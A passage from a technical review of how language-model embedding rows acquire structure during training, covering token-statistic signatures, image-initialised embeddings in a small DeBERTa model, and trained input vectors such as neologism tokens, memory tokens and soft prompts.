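By pass 1,100, the odd numbers had separated from the even ones. The order-zero signature cannot explain this, because it makes neighbours almost identical. The order-one signature can. To compare it with an embedding, Yao and colleagues compress it by giving each context number *j* a weight and summing over *j*. If all weights are 1, the result is the order-zero signature again. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1, the cosine between the compressed signatures of *a* and *b* becomes

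(−1)^(a − b) × (1 − |a − b| / 40).

Neighbouring numbers now have a cosine of −0.975, and numbers two apart have a cosine of 0.95. The alternating weights are the highest-frequency wave that fits on 40 numbers. During training, the embeddings came to match this wave more closely and the constant component less closely.

Addition does not require an odd–even split. When Yao and colleagues did ten runs, changing only the random seed, the embeddings aligned with waves of different frequencies. So the random start can influence which of the available statistics a row expresses, even if the row shows no trace of the starting vector.

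They also fitted the weights freely at each stage of training, using some pairs of numbers to fit and the rest to test. This check is weaker than it looks because, in the addition task, the predicted similarity depends only on the difference between the two numbers, whatever the weights are. The prediction for (3, 7) is the same as for (4, 8), so a test pair usually has an equivalent among the pairs used for fitting. The comparison with fixed waves is more convincing because the frequency is its only free parameter.

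Learning was slower when every number had the same order-zero signature. This happens in a version of the task where sums wrap around at 40, and early training turned all the rows to nearly the same direction. At that stage, a network with fixed random embeddings did better than one with trainable embeddings because its near-orthogonal rows kept the numbers distinct. In a related task with numbers from 1 to 20, Yao and colleagues varied the value at which the sums wrapped around. The network took thousands of passes to reach 95% accuracy when that value was 4, 5, 10 or 20, which divide 20 evenly and so make all the order-zero signatures identical. It typically took a few hundred passes at the other values.

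### The test on a language model

Yao and colleagues then trained a 0.7-billion-parameter transformer on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English web pages, Wikipedia, code and mathematics. For the 200 most frequent eligible tokens, they computed the cosines between all 19,900 pairs of rows and correlated them with the cosines between the tokens' order-zero signatures. The correlation rose quickly from nearly zero to a pronounced peak early in training, then fell gradually and settled above zero. The syntactic measures that Papadimitriou and Prince tracked in Pythia also peaked early and then partly declined.

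To look for order-one information, they recorded how often each token *k* came next when token *j* had occurred anywhere earlier in the text. A probe (a small model) learned one weight for each context token *j*, shared by all the tokens under study, and summed over *j* as in the addition task. They fitted it to the cosines between some of the 200 tokens by minimising the squared error, then measured the error on pairs of tokens left out of the fitting. This test is stronger than the one in the addition task, and it is needed because a probe with up to 60,416 weights could fit 19,900 cosines without capturing any general pattern. The held-out error fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of training.

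The probe could have a low error even if the rows contained no information about context. If it gives all context tokens equal weight, it comes close to recovering the order-zero signature, so it could succeed without using context. If the cosines vary little, it could also succeed by always predicting their average. With a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, that prediction has a mean squared error of 0.0025. Comparing the probe with an order-zero version and with a constant prediction, on the same held-out tokens, would show how much the context adds.

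The declining match with the order-zero signature also fits the theory, but any other change to the table would reduce the match too, including the growing organisation by frequency seen in Pythia. The 200 most frequent tokens are also the easiest case, since they receive the most consistent gradients. Yao and Xu used the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each of their datasets and found that order-zero signatures predicted high cosines between rows better than low ones. They also approximated the tied table of Qwen2.5-3B from a sample of general text, and recovered blocks of similar tokens and the numerical order of the digits. They caution that this may not work for other public models, because it depends on a model's initialisation and actual training data.

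### How much the starting scale matters

Smaller starting rows make learned structure easier to see in the pairwise cosines. Suppose training adds a displacement of length 1 to each row of a table with *d* = 1024. The starting rows have length 1 with γ = 0.5, a common default, and length 0.125 with γ = 0.8. If the displacements of two rows have a cosine of 0.8, the trained rows have a cosine of about 0.4 with γ = 0.5 and 0.79 with γ = 0.8.

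The starting scale also affects what a network learns first. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, trained two-layer transformers on addition problems mixed with problems whose answers were random, which the model could only memorise. With a large starting scale (γ = 0.3), the model learned both at about the same rate and made no progress on new combinations of numbers. With a small starting scale (γ = 0.8), it learned addition much faster and generalised to new combinations. In a simpler network that also had a small starting scale, the embeddings of the addition tokens soon formed an ordered pattern. The embeddings of the memorisation tokens stayed almost parallel, because random answers give every token nearly the same order-zero signature.

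Small embeddings may not suppress higher-order signatures in the way the derivation describes. Most of the arithmetic networks in *Context Staircase* use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, however small they are. Shrinking all the embeddings a hundredfold therefore leaves the derivative unchanged, and context tokens affect the gradient at full strength from the first step. Yao and colleagues point out that polynomials can approximate ReLU near zero. But to keep the approximation equally good over a smaller range, the quadratic coefficient has to grow in inverse proportion to the range, which cancels the suppression.

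Their language model raises a similar problem because its RMSNorm rescales the input to each layer, so small embeddings are no longer small when they reach the layers. Small weights inside the layers could still limit the influence of context early on, but by a different mechanism. The theory's late stage, in which embedding entries become large, may not occur in practice either. In OLMo 2, typical entries were still far below 1 after 300,000 steps. Whether the usual starting scale counts as small also depends on the model's width. A standard deviation of 0.02 corresponds to γ = 0.56 at *d* = 1024, but γ falls below 0.5 in models wider than 2,500.

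The first equation of this section suggests a simpler reason for the sequence. The direct push on a row is proportional to P(k | a) − q(k | a), which shrinks to zero as the model learns which tokens tend to follow *a*. After that, only errors that depend on the context can keep moving the row. This argument works for ReLU and normalised networks, and it doesn't require the embeddings to start small. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) offers another explanation, that training in effect factorises a matrix of which words follow which contexts and learns its strongest components first. A pattern that holds in most contexts is likely to be strong, so all three accounts predict that the model learns simple next-token statistics early. Their predictions would differ for a strong pattern that depends on a particular context token, which the model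 would learn late under the theory of signatures but early under the factorisation account.

### Word order and causation

The first analysis treats a context as an unordered collection of tokens, so it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The analysis of attention accounts for positions, but only for signatures with up to two context tokens. The order-one test on the language model records only whether a token has occurred earlier, not its position, so it provides no evidence about whether word-order statistics enter the rows.

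Experiments on the small networks provide direct evidence that the data cause the structure. Yao and colleagues gave one token random answers drawn from a uniform, normal, Poisson or exponential distribution. Within 200 passes, the scores computed from that token's row closely matched the chosen distribution. They also built fixed embeddings from order-one signatures, and a network with these embeddings learned wrap-around addition substantially faster than one that trained its own. But a network with only attention developed similar structure in its embeddings and still failed at the same task, so the information in a row is useful only if the rest of the network can process it.

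The evidence from the language model consists only of similarities. Tokens with similar successors tend to be alike in other ways, such as part of speech and preceding words, and any of these could explain some of the match. To separate these factors, one could take two tokens that occur in similar contexts and change what follows one of them throughout the training text, without changing what precedes it. In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, the derivation predicts that the two tokens' input embeddings will move apart early in training while their output embeddings remain similar.

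## Embeddings started from images: vectors that turn away while relations persist

In the experiments so far, embedding rows started as random numbers, so anything they kept of their start was noise. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) instead filled about 21,000 of a small language model's input rows with vectors computed from photographs before training it on text. The title refers to Augustine's account of learning to speak by watching his elders point at things and name them. Starting from image vectors makes it possible to test separately whether training preserves the vectors themselves and whether it preserves the similarities among them.

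### From image regions to embedding rows

The photographs come from four datasets with 563,000 labelled regions. For each word, Bylinina took every region whose label contains it, ran the image through a frozen vision model, and averaged the model's features within the region. Bylinina then averaged the results over all of the word's regions to get a vector of 768 numbers, the same width as the language model's embeddings. After centring the vectors, Bylinina scaled each one to the typical size of a random row. If the tokenizer split a word, each piece received a share of the word's vector. Tokens whose words didn't appear in any label kept their random initial vectors.

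The vision models learned from images without captions, but the vectors still contain some information about language. In a label such as "red shirt", both words receive the features of the same region, so words that often occur together in labels get similar vectors. This is also how "the" and "every" got image vectors. In the main model, image vectors cover 29% of the vocabulary and about 87% of the tokens in running text.

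The language model is DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 12 layers and learns to fill in masked tokens from the context on both sides. Bylinina trained it for ten passes over 9.9 million words of machine-written paraphrases, simple encyclopedia articles, books and telephone conversations. Its control has the same architecture, data, data order and random seed, but every row of its embedding table starts with random values. Bylinina trained nine image-started models, combining three vocabulary sizes with three vision models. The results below come mainly from the model that combines a 75,000-token vocabulary with SAM, a vision model trained to outline objects. Bylinina trained that model and its control three times each, with different random seeds.

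The paper is unclear about whether the output embeddings are tied to the input embeddings. It calls them tied but also says they start as usual, which is impossible if they share a table that starts from image vectors. If they are tied, the image vectors also directly affected the model's predictions from the first step, and every row of the table received output gradients.

### Small gains that are hard to trace to words

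The main test of visual knowledge is Visual Property Swap, or VP-Swap. Lin, Rust and colleagues introduced it in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) for text models that had received further training on images paired with text. That training gave essentially no benefit on their word-meaning tasks, which included VP-Swap. Bylinina rebuilt the test from the words in the new model's own training text. Each item compares two sentences, such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". A sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives its tokens when each is hidden in turn. The model passes an item if the sensible sentence scores higher.

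Untrained models got 49–51% of the 7,416 items right, about the same as guessing. By the end of training, the image-started model scored higher than its control by 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 percentage points in the three runs. It also scored higher on COMPS, an existing test of object properties, by 1.3 points on average across the nine configurations. Scores on grammar tests showed no consistent change.

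Pairs in which both nouns had image vectors gained about 3 points, against about 1 point for other pairs, but this difference may reflect word frequency rather than the image vectors, because nouns in photograph labels tend to be frequent. The two highest frequency bins contain 726 pairs in which both nouns had image vectors and only three other pairs. When Bylinina reweighted the two groups to the same frequency profile, their gains were 1.2 and 1.0 points. The groups are also not fully separate, because 76% of the nouns counted as having no image vector contain at least one token that has one.

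Bylinina tried to break this link by generating pictures for 1,155 rarer words, but the extra vectors brought no further gain. This was a poor test because the new vectors were so similar to one another, with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.71, compared with 0.002 for the originals. They mostly encoded the image generator's rendering style, which does little to distinguish words.

Prediction loss on unseen text measures more directly which tokens benefit. Negative numbers in this table mean the image-started model predicted masked tokens better than its control.

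| Token class | Mean change in loss (nats) | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | −0.080 | −0.111 to −0.033 |
| Abstract words | +0.013 | −0.008 to +0.048 |
| Words of middling concreteness | −0.032 | −0.071 to +0.011 |
| Concrete words | −0.047 | −0.094 to +0.001 |
| Other tokens with image vectors | −0.138 | −0.190 to −0.094 |
| Tokens without image vectors | −0.012 | −0.053 to +0.012 |

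A change of −0.080 nats means the model gives the hidden token about 8% more probability on a geometric average. Only function words and the "other" class improved in all three runs. Abstract words did slightly worse on average, although the paper's abstract lists them with function words as benefiting in every run. The tokens without image vectors changed by up to 0.053 in a single run, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

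Even the clear improvements might come from the way image vectors cluster the embedding rows, rather than from what the photographs show. A training run with the same vectors assigned to the wrong words would distinguish between the two explanations.

### The vectors turn, but they may still be there

Over 100 million words of training, the mean cosine between the image-started rows and their *anchors*, the image vectors they started from, fell from 1.00 to about 0.15. Bylinina then used RSA to compare the pairwise cosines among the trained rows with those among the anchors, and found a correlation of 0.31. The same comparison gave 0.10 for the control's rows for these words, which had not started from the anchors. Bylinina concludes that training overwrites each word's position but preserves part of how the words are arranged relative to one another.

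A second result seems to support this. If the benefit came from staying close to the anchor, words that drifted less should have gained more on VP-Swap, but the correlation between drift and gain was −0.017 over 816 words. Some words have only three test items, so their measured gains are very noisy, and this noise could hide a moderate relationship. The overall gain also can't be traced to the words with image vectors, so gains for single words are a doubtful measure of what those vectors contribute.

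The anchors may not have been "overwritten". A mean cosine of 0.15 is about four times the chance level in 768 dimensions, and weight decay was mild. The learning rate rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴ over 4,000 steps and then falls along a cosine curve. The model card for *deberta-base-75k*, the control, lists checkpoints up to step 25,740. If the rate falls to zero by then, the rates for all steps add up to about 2.6, and weight decay of 0.01 would remove less than 3% of each anchor. Unless the gradients removed more, each row still contains almost all of its anchor and has grown to about 6.5 times its original length. Measuring the lengths of the trained rows would test this. The low cosine therefore doesn't rule out that the model still uses the original visual vectors.

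### Rotation and independent drift

Two toy calculations show how far cosine to start and relational structure can come apart.

In the first, three words start at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Rotating the plane by 90 degrees turns (x, y) into (−y, x).

| Word | Start | After rotation | Cosine to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| *b* | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| *c* | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

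Each vector now has a cosine of 0 with its starting value, but the pairwise cosines are still 0.8 for *a* and *b*, 0.6 for *b* and *c*, and 0 for *a* and *c*. The same works in 768 dimensions, which divide into 384 perpendicular planes. Rotating each plane by 81.4 degrees gives any row a cosine of 0.15 with its starting value and leaves the RSA correlation at 1.

In the second calculation, each row keeps a cosine of c to its anchor and otherwise drifts in its own random direction. As in the estimate for Pythia, the expected cosine between two trained rows is c² times the cosine between their anchors. At c = 0.15, c² is 0.0225, so two words whose anchors had a cosine of 0.8 have an expected cosine of 0.018, about 2% of the original.

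Rotation therefore preserves the relational structure completely, while independent drift almost eliminates the part of the pairwise cosines that comes from the start. It does not follow that independent drift gives an RSA correlation of 0.02. RSA measures whether the cosines vary together, not how large they are. Under the assumptions above, the expected correlation is

c² × σ₀ / σ₁,

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the pairwise cosines among the anchors and σ₁ is the standard deviation among the trained rows. For random starting vectors σ₀ is small, which gives the limit of about c² used earlier for Pythia. Image vectors form clusters, such as animals or furniture, and so σ₀ can be several times larger.

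### What the data favour

A rotation of the whole set would give a correlation close to 1, so with an observed correlation of 0.31, rotation can't be the full explanation. Independent drift could produce 0.31 only if the anchors' cosines varied about 14 times as much as those of the trained rows, which is implausible. The rows therefore seem to have moved partly together.

But the 0.31 comes from raw cosines. An appendix repeats the comparison after centring, which subtracts each set's mean vector from the vectors in that set. For the 1,011 nouns behind the main result, the correlation falls from 0.31 to 0.09, and the control's falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Most of the 0.31 therefore seems to reflect how much of one shared direction each row contains. Pairs of rows with a lot of that direction have high cosines, so two tables can match on those amounts and on little else. *Attention Mean Fields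 Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) centres its vectors before RSA because a shared offset would otherwise dominate every similarity.

Independent drift is enough to explain the correlation of 0.09 if the anchors' cosines vary four times as much as those of the trained rows, for example with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.05. A smaller difference in spread is enough if the nouns stayed closer to their anchors than the average row did. Thirty common nouns that Bylinina examined separately, such as "dog" and "chair", had a mean cosine of 0.34 to their anchors. At that value c² is 0.12, and the correlation reaches 0.09 even if the two spreads are about equal.

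The centred results therefore slightly favour the less surprising account, in which each row keeps some of its own anchor and adds a larger learned vector, but they don't exclude a partial rotation. The learned vectors aren't random, since training on text gives similar words similar rows whether or not the rows start from images.

Function words kept more of their anchors' geometry than nouns did. A set of 64, including "the", "not" and "three", had a mean cosine of 0.44 to their anchors. Their RSA correlation was 0.45, and centring raised it to 0.68, compared with 0.16 for the control. The mean cosine c = 0.44 gives c² = 0.19, so independent drift would explain the 0.68 only if the anchors' pairwise cosines varied about 3.5 times as much as those of the trained rows.

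This looks like the reverse of the pattern in Pythia and OLMo, where the most frequent words kept the least of their random start. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) found something similar to Bylinina's result after starting from GPT-2's embeddings and training them for another 600,000 steps. Frequent function words were among the tokens that turned least, while punctuation marks and rare symbols turned most. A plausible explanation is that gradients replace a random start but change a useful one little. Measuring how far the same function words turned from their random start in Bylinina's control would test this.

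### Would a rotation be expected?

There is some reason to doubt that training would rotate a whole table. A rotation is harmless only if the rest of the model rotates with it. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, treat this joint rotation as a symmetry of the loss. The gradient has no component along directions in which the loss stays constant, so plain gradient descent doesn't push the whole model to turn. Adam doesn't have the same symmetry, because it rescales each coordinate separately. The symmetry isn't exact in DeBERTa either. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. An arbitrary rotation leaves the model's output unchanged only after the model is rewritten with RMSNorm.

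On the other hand, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that activations rotated within one training run of Pythia-70M. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs activations from a set of learned features, on the third-layer activations of one checkpoint and applied it to another. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, its explained variance was −0.86, worse than always predicting the mean. Applying a single fitted rotation raised it to 0.73. The reported size of that rotation implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between a direction and its rotated version, which is a much smaller turn than a cosine of 0.15 would require. However, these are activations inside the network, and much of an embedding table's early movement could happen before step 3,000.

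### Fitting a rotation to the embeddings

The same method could distinguish between the two accounts of the image-started rows. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to find the best rotation (strictly, a rotation or reflection). If the anchors are the columns of a matrix X and the corresponding trained rows are the columns of Y, the best rotation is Q = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ.

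They also prove that such a rotation must exist if all pairwise dot products stay nearly the same. For vectors of length 1 in D dimensions, if the root-mean-square difference between the dot products is δ, the best rotation leaves a mean squared distance of at most √(2D) δ. With D = 768, guaranteeing an average cosine of 0.75 after rotation requires δ to be no more than about 0.013. An RSA correlation of 0.31 is far too low to guarantee this, so checking it requires fitting the rotation and measuring the average cosine.

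The rotation needs to be tested on words that weren't used to fit it. A rotation in 768 dimensions has nearly 295,000 free parameters, and fitting one between 21,000 anchors and unrelated random rows would produce an average cosine of about 0.16. The problem is far worse with only 64 function words, because a rotation can always align two sets of nearly orthogonal vectors well. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of bilingual language models, avoids this problem by fitting its transformations on one set of concepts and evaluating them on another.

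For Bylinina's model, one would centre the anchors and the trained rows, fit the rotation on half of the words, and apply it to the anchors of the other half. The rotation would make the cosine between those anchors and their trained rows much higher if the rows had rotated together, but no higher if they had drifted independently.

The control needs the same comparison, because training on text can produce matching arrangements in tables that started from different vectors. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that pairwise distances between embeddings were highly correlated across most models of the same family, although in Llama 3 models with untied tables this held only for the output embeddings. Only an improvement larger than the control's would show that the image-started rows had kept their original arrangement. Bylinina has released the image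 vectors and the intermediate checkpoints, so this comparison requires no new training.

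## Training new input vectors for a frozen model

In Pythia, OLMo and Bylinina's model, the embeddings and the layers trained together, so the layers could adapt as a row of the embedding matrix changed direction. Frozen layers can't adapt. If training then finds two very different input vectors that produce the same output, the same fixed network must be responding to both in the same way.

### Turning "bark" into "neigh"

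An informal experiment with ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in masked words, shows how little an input vector may need to change. The model completes "The animal that says bark is a ___" with "dog", but predicts "horse" when "neigh" replaces "bark". With the model's weights frozen, the experiment used gradient descent to adjust the first sentence's input vectors until the model's prediction matched the one it made for the second.

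At the start of training, the gradients had a cosine of about −0.01 with the original embeddings. ModernBERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries, and two unrelated vectors of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.03, so the gradients were as close to orthogonal to the embeddings as random vectors would be.

The Adam optimizer soon made the two predictions match. After 500 steps, the vector for "bark" had moved 0.8, while the original vectors for "bark" and "neigh" are about 2.5 apart. Even after 10,000 steps, the changed vector was closer to the original vector for "bark" than to any other token's vector, by both cosine similarity and distance. If the original vectors for "bark" and "neigh" are orthogonal and equally long, each has a length of about 1.8, and moving the "bark" vector 0.8 perpendicular to its original direction leaves it with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the original.

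The displacement pointed more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, but with a cosine of only about 0.3. The vector had covered 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the 2.5 distance to "neigh", or about a tenth of the way, and most of its movement was in other directions. The model gave the "horse" answer without receiving anything close to the embedding of "neigh". But the optimizer could adjust every word in the sentence, so "bark" did not have to produce the whole change. The example was also hand-picked and something of an outlier among the 64 in a larger run.

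The next run started from random vectors with the same overall spread as the embedding table, instead of the words' embeddings. Training still converged, and again no vector moved far enough to change its nearest token. A repeat with Llama-3.2-1B started from 64 random sequences of varying lengths and trained them towards the "neigh" prediction. The average mismatch between the predicted and target distributions (their KL divergence) fell below 0.01 in under 1,000 steps, and nearly every coordinate moved by less than 0.02. This time the nearest tokens changed to words that made no sense in the sentence. This may be because a random vector has no close neighbour and many tokens are almost equally near, so a small move can change which is nearest.

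In both models the displacement was spread over all the coordinates. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a few special coordinates control the output, because Adam largely evens out the differences between gradient entries. Plain gradient descent would be a better test because it keeps those differences. Neither method would rule out a few special directions that each mix many coordinates.

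### Why the gradient is orthogonal to the vector

Suppose that the loss L depends on the direction of an input vector e but not on its length. Then for every positive number α,

L(αe) = L(e).

The right side does not change with α, so its derivative with respect to α is zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of the left side at α = 1 is e · ∇L(e). Therefore

e · ∇L(e) = 0,

and the gradient is exactly orthogonal to the vector. Moving along e only changes its length, which has no effect on the loss.

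ModernBERT comes close to this ideal because it normalises each input vector before adding it to the residual stream. The vector's length matters slightly, only because the denominator includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. In Llama and most other current models, the unnormalised vector enters the residual stream, so its length matters relative to what the layers add. If the input is (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), the sum points 45° away from the input. Doubling the input changes the sum to (2, 1), which is only 27° away. The sum now has a different direction, so later layers receive a different input even after normalisation. The gradient in such a model can therefore have a component along e, which is small if the output depends little on the input's length relative to what the layers add.

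The derivation explains very little of the geometry. It rules out an effect on the output for only one direction in 1,024, or two in ModernBERT, whose normalisation also ignores the mean of the entries. The measured cosine of −0.01 doesn't confirm the derivation, because chance alone would produce a value that small.

There is a practical consequence, though. By Pythagoras, a step of length s orthogonal to the current vector adds s² to its squared length. After n such steps,

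|eₙ|² = |e₀|² + ns².

A loss that is independent of a vector's length doesn't reverse this growth, so the vector can become much longer during training. Adam's steps are not exactly orthogonal to the vector, but they can also lengthen it.

### Adding one new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a single new word that works in many prompts. They added one row to the input table of Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open model from Google, and froze everything else. The new row started as a copy of the row for "accurate" or "single". Each training prompt consisted of a question and a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. The target was an answer with the desired property.

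They used 700 questions with three answers each for every concept. Their loss rewarded the row both for making the desired answer more likely and for favouring it over the model's usual answer. They measured success by how much of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training answers the new word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score).

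A word trained for single-sentence answers closed 98% of the gap between an average of 42.9 sentences and an average of 1.2. The average over seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers, was 92%. Long answers were the exception, at 36%. With a plain likelihood loss, the average fell to 70%, so the objective can change the results considerably even with the same model and number of trainable values.

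Some of the new rows became unusually long, as one might expect from the growth described above, so Hewitt and colleagues tried penalizing lengths above 1. With varied training prompts, the penalty raised the average gap closed on the standard test from 94% to 106%, so a new word does not need the extra length to work by itself. In prompts that combined two new words, however, the penalty lowered the average from 76% to 54%.

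*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) trained a new word for short answers in Mistral 7B Instruct. The word's embedding row has only 4,096 numbers, but it cut the average answer from 303 words to 53 and closed 95.5% of the gap. The paper compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. The LoRA had 3.4 million parameters, but its average answer was longer than the original model's because some answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. The median answer was much shorter, and the paper did not search for the best LoRA settings, so the comparison is a poor guide to what LoRA can do.

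A written instruction to be brief closed 94.8% of the gap, almost as much as the new word. Mistral could already write short answers, so the new word's row only had to trigger an existing ability. Triggering an ability takes far less information than teaching one, and a few directions might be enough to hold that information.

### Synonyms that only models share

Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma what the single-sentence token meant. Its reply wrongly described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed ten synonyms, including "no", "absence" and "lack". When they used one of these synonyms and asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. The same request to Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4.

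They call such words *machine-only synonyms*, meaning that the words look odd or unrelated to people but make a model behave as the new token does. Not every odd word has this effect. In a later list for the same token, "statement" closed 86% of the gap and "text" 60%, while "record" closed none. The word "lack" isn't entirely arbitrary either, since a person might also take "a lack answer" to mean one with something missing. Gemini never received the trained vector, so the success of "lack" there shows that two models interpret the English word similarly.

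Most one-word synonyms were weak substitutes. Gemma's first synonym closed 25% of the gap on average over the seven concepts, and the best closed 39%. Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, closed 83%.

Many of the synonyms fit the word that the row started from better than the behaviour it learned. The token for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". A token that made the model use the word "like" as often as possible started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these closed more than 5% of the gap, although the token itself closed 103%. The trained row seems to have kept enough of "single" to determine how Gemma answered a question about the token's meaning, while what training added determined how Gemma wrote. A nearest-neighbour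 search that returned "single" would have helped predict that answer, but not the token's effect on Gemma's writing.

### How far the new rows move

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measured where such rows end up in three larger models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. They trained new words as labels for unwanted behaviours, such as giving reckless sports advice. Each new word's input and output rows started as copies of the rows for "thing". Training used questions such as whether a given answer showed the behaviour, and penalised rows longer than the typical row in the table.

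In Qwen and Gemma, the trained input rows ended far from "thing". In OLMo they stayed close, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80 across the behaviours and 0.77 for the sports word. By the formula for orthogonal displacements, a cosine of 0.77 means the row moved a distance of about 0.83 times its starting length.

A high cosine to the starting word doesn't mean that little was learned, because the rows that stayed close learned their task well. On held-out questions about the sports behaviour, two OLMo words averaged 94% and 98% accuracy, and two Gemma words averaged 75% and 88%. When Africa and Holmes asked each model what its sports word meant, OLMo's answers were mostly "entity", "object" and "thing", as they were for an untrained copy of "thing". Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", but "risky" and "careless" also appeared. Gemma's answers were mostly verbs such as "understand" and "lied".

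The lengths of the original rows might explain part of the difference, since the same displacement turns a long row less than a short one. OLMo's row for "thing" may be longer than Qwen's, because Ai2 trained OLMo 3 without weight decay on its embeddings. Comparing the lengths of the displacements as well as the angles would test this.

After further fine-tuning with the new words as labels, Africa and Holmes also found no link between a row's distance from existing words and how distinct the internal states it produced were. OLMo's states differed most from those produced by ordinary prompts, even though its rows had stayed closest to an ordinary word.

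### How much text one vector can hold

A request for short answers needs little information. To find out how much a vector can carry, Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, gave a frozen model one new token with a random vector, placed it before a text, and trained only that vector so that the model would predict the text. The model can then reproduce the entire text from the trained memory token alone. Each new text needs its own vector.

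The table below shows how many of 20 texts each model reproduced exactly. The short and medium texts are pieces of an English blog post, and the long ones come from a Spanish university website.

| Model | Entries in the vector | About 23 tokens | About 213 tokens | About 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 17 | 7 | 3 |
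| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The smaller models failed at least partly because of the optimization. Sastre and Rosá stopped after 3,000 steps and used a higher learning rate for the largest model. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues stored up to 512 tokens in one input vector for Llama 3.2 1B and up to 1,568 in one for Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

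The model's own knowledge of language supplies some of that text, so Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removes. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was about 4,870 bits for passages from books and 4,540 for lists of random words. The model could reproduce up to 792 tokens of these lists. Fan fiction published after the model's release gave nearly the same result as the books, so the vector does more than point to a memorised passage. Identifying one token in Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 takes 17 bits, so one input vector can carry well over 200 times that much information. This is still only about 7% of the 65,536 bits in a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers.

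Vectors that meet the 99% criterion can still fail to reproduce the text. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that the remaining errors fall mostly on the first two tokens, and that a wrong first token usually makes everything after it wrong too. With the vectors from one set of runs, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 99.96% of tokens correctly when given the right preceding text, but only 40% when it had to generate the text itself. With those from another set, it generated only about 1% correctly. They solved this by adding one token of text at a time and continuing only after the model could reproduce everything so far. The resulting vectors held 1,438 tokens on average, all of which the model generated correctly.

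How much information a vector can hold depends on the trained network that processes it as well as on the vector itself. Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layers of several models, briefly retrained them, and repeated the test. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B could recover 97 tokens from a vector, and four layers could recover 400. However, embeddings trained around random layers can also solve some tasks.

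A vector that reproduces a text may not be a useful summary of it. When Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector before the original text, Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, fell from 62% to about 41%. On another benchmark, a random vector did little harm, so the loss comes from what training put into the vector. Preventing the first several layers from attending to the vector restored the accuracy, but the model could no longer reconstruct the text. The vector seems to push the early layers into a state that produces the right words in order but interferes with the model's normal use of the text.

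### The nearest word explains little

Soft prompts are trained vectors that replace or supplement a written instruction. A natural way to interpret one is to find the nearest ordinary word. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) tested how much that word reveals in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*. They trained 4,800 vectors to represent 40 visual concepts in three frozen models, one each for generating images, detecting objects and classifying pictures.

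Each vector started at the embedding of an existing word, its anchor, and had to stay within a distance δD of it, where δ is a fixed fraction and D is the distance from the anchor to the nearest other word. At δ = 0.5, the vector is at most D/2 from its anchor. Every other word is at least D from the anchor, so by the triangle inequality it is at least D/2 from the vector. The anchor therefore remains the nearest word, unless another word is exactly as close.

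Performance stopped improving at about this limit on how far vectors could move. Unrelated anchors worked as well as related ones. For example, a vector whose nearest word was "cat" could make the image generator draw a vase. The nearest word shows where the optimizer started, and the vector's small difference from that word determines the picture.

The text encoder, the part of the image generator that processes the prompt, amplifies this difference. Trabucco and colleagues trained a vector for "sombrero" near the vector for "strawberry". When they used only the encoder's first layers, the generator produced images of strawberries. With more layers, the internal representation moved away from strawberries, and with the full encoder the generator produced a sombrero. Neighbouring input vectors can therefore produce similar states in the early layers and very different ones later.

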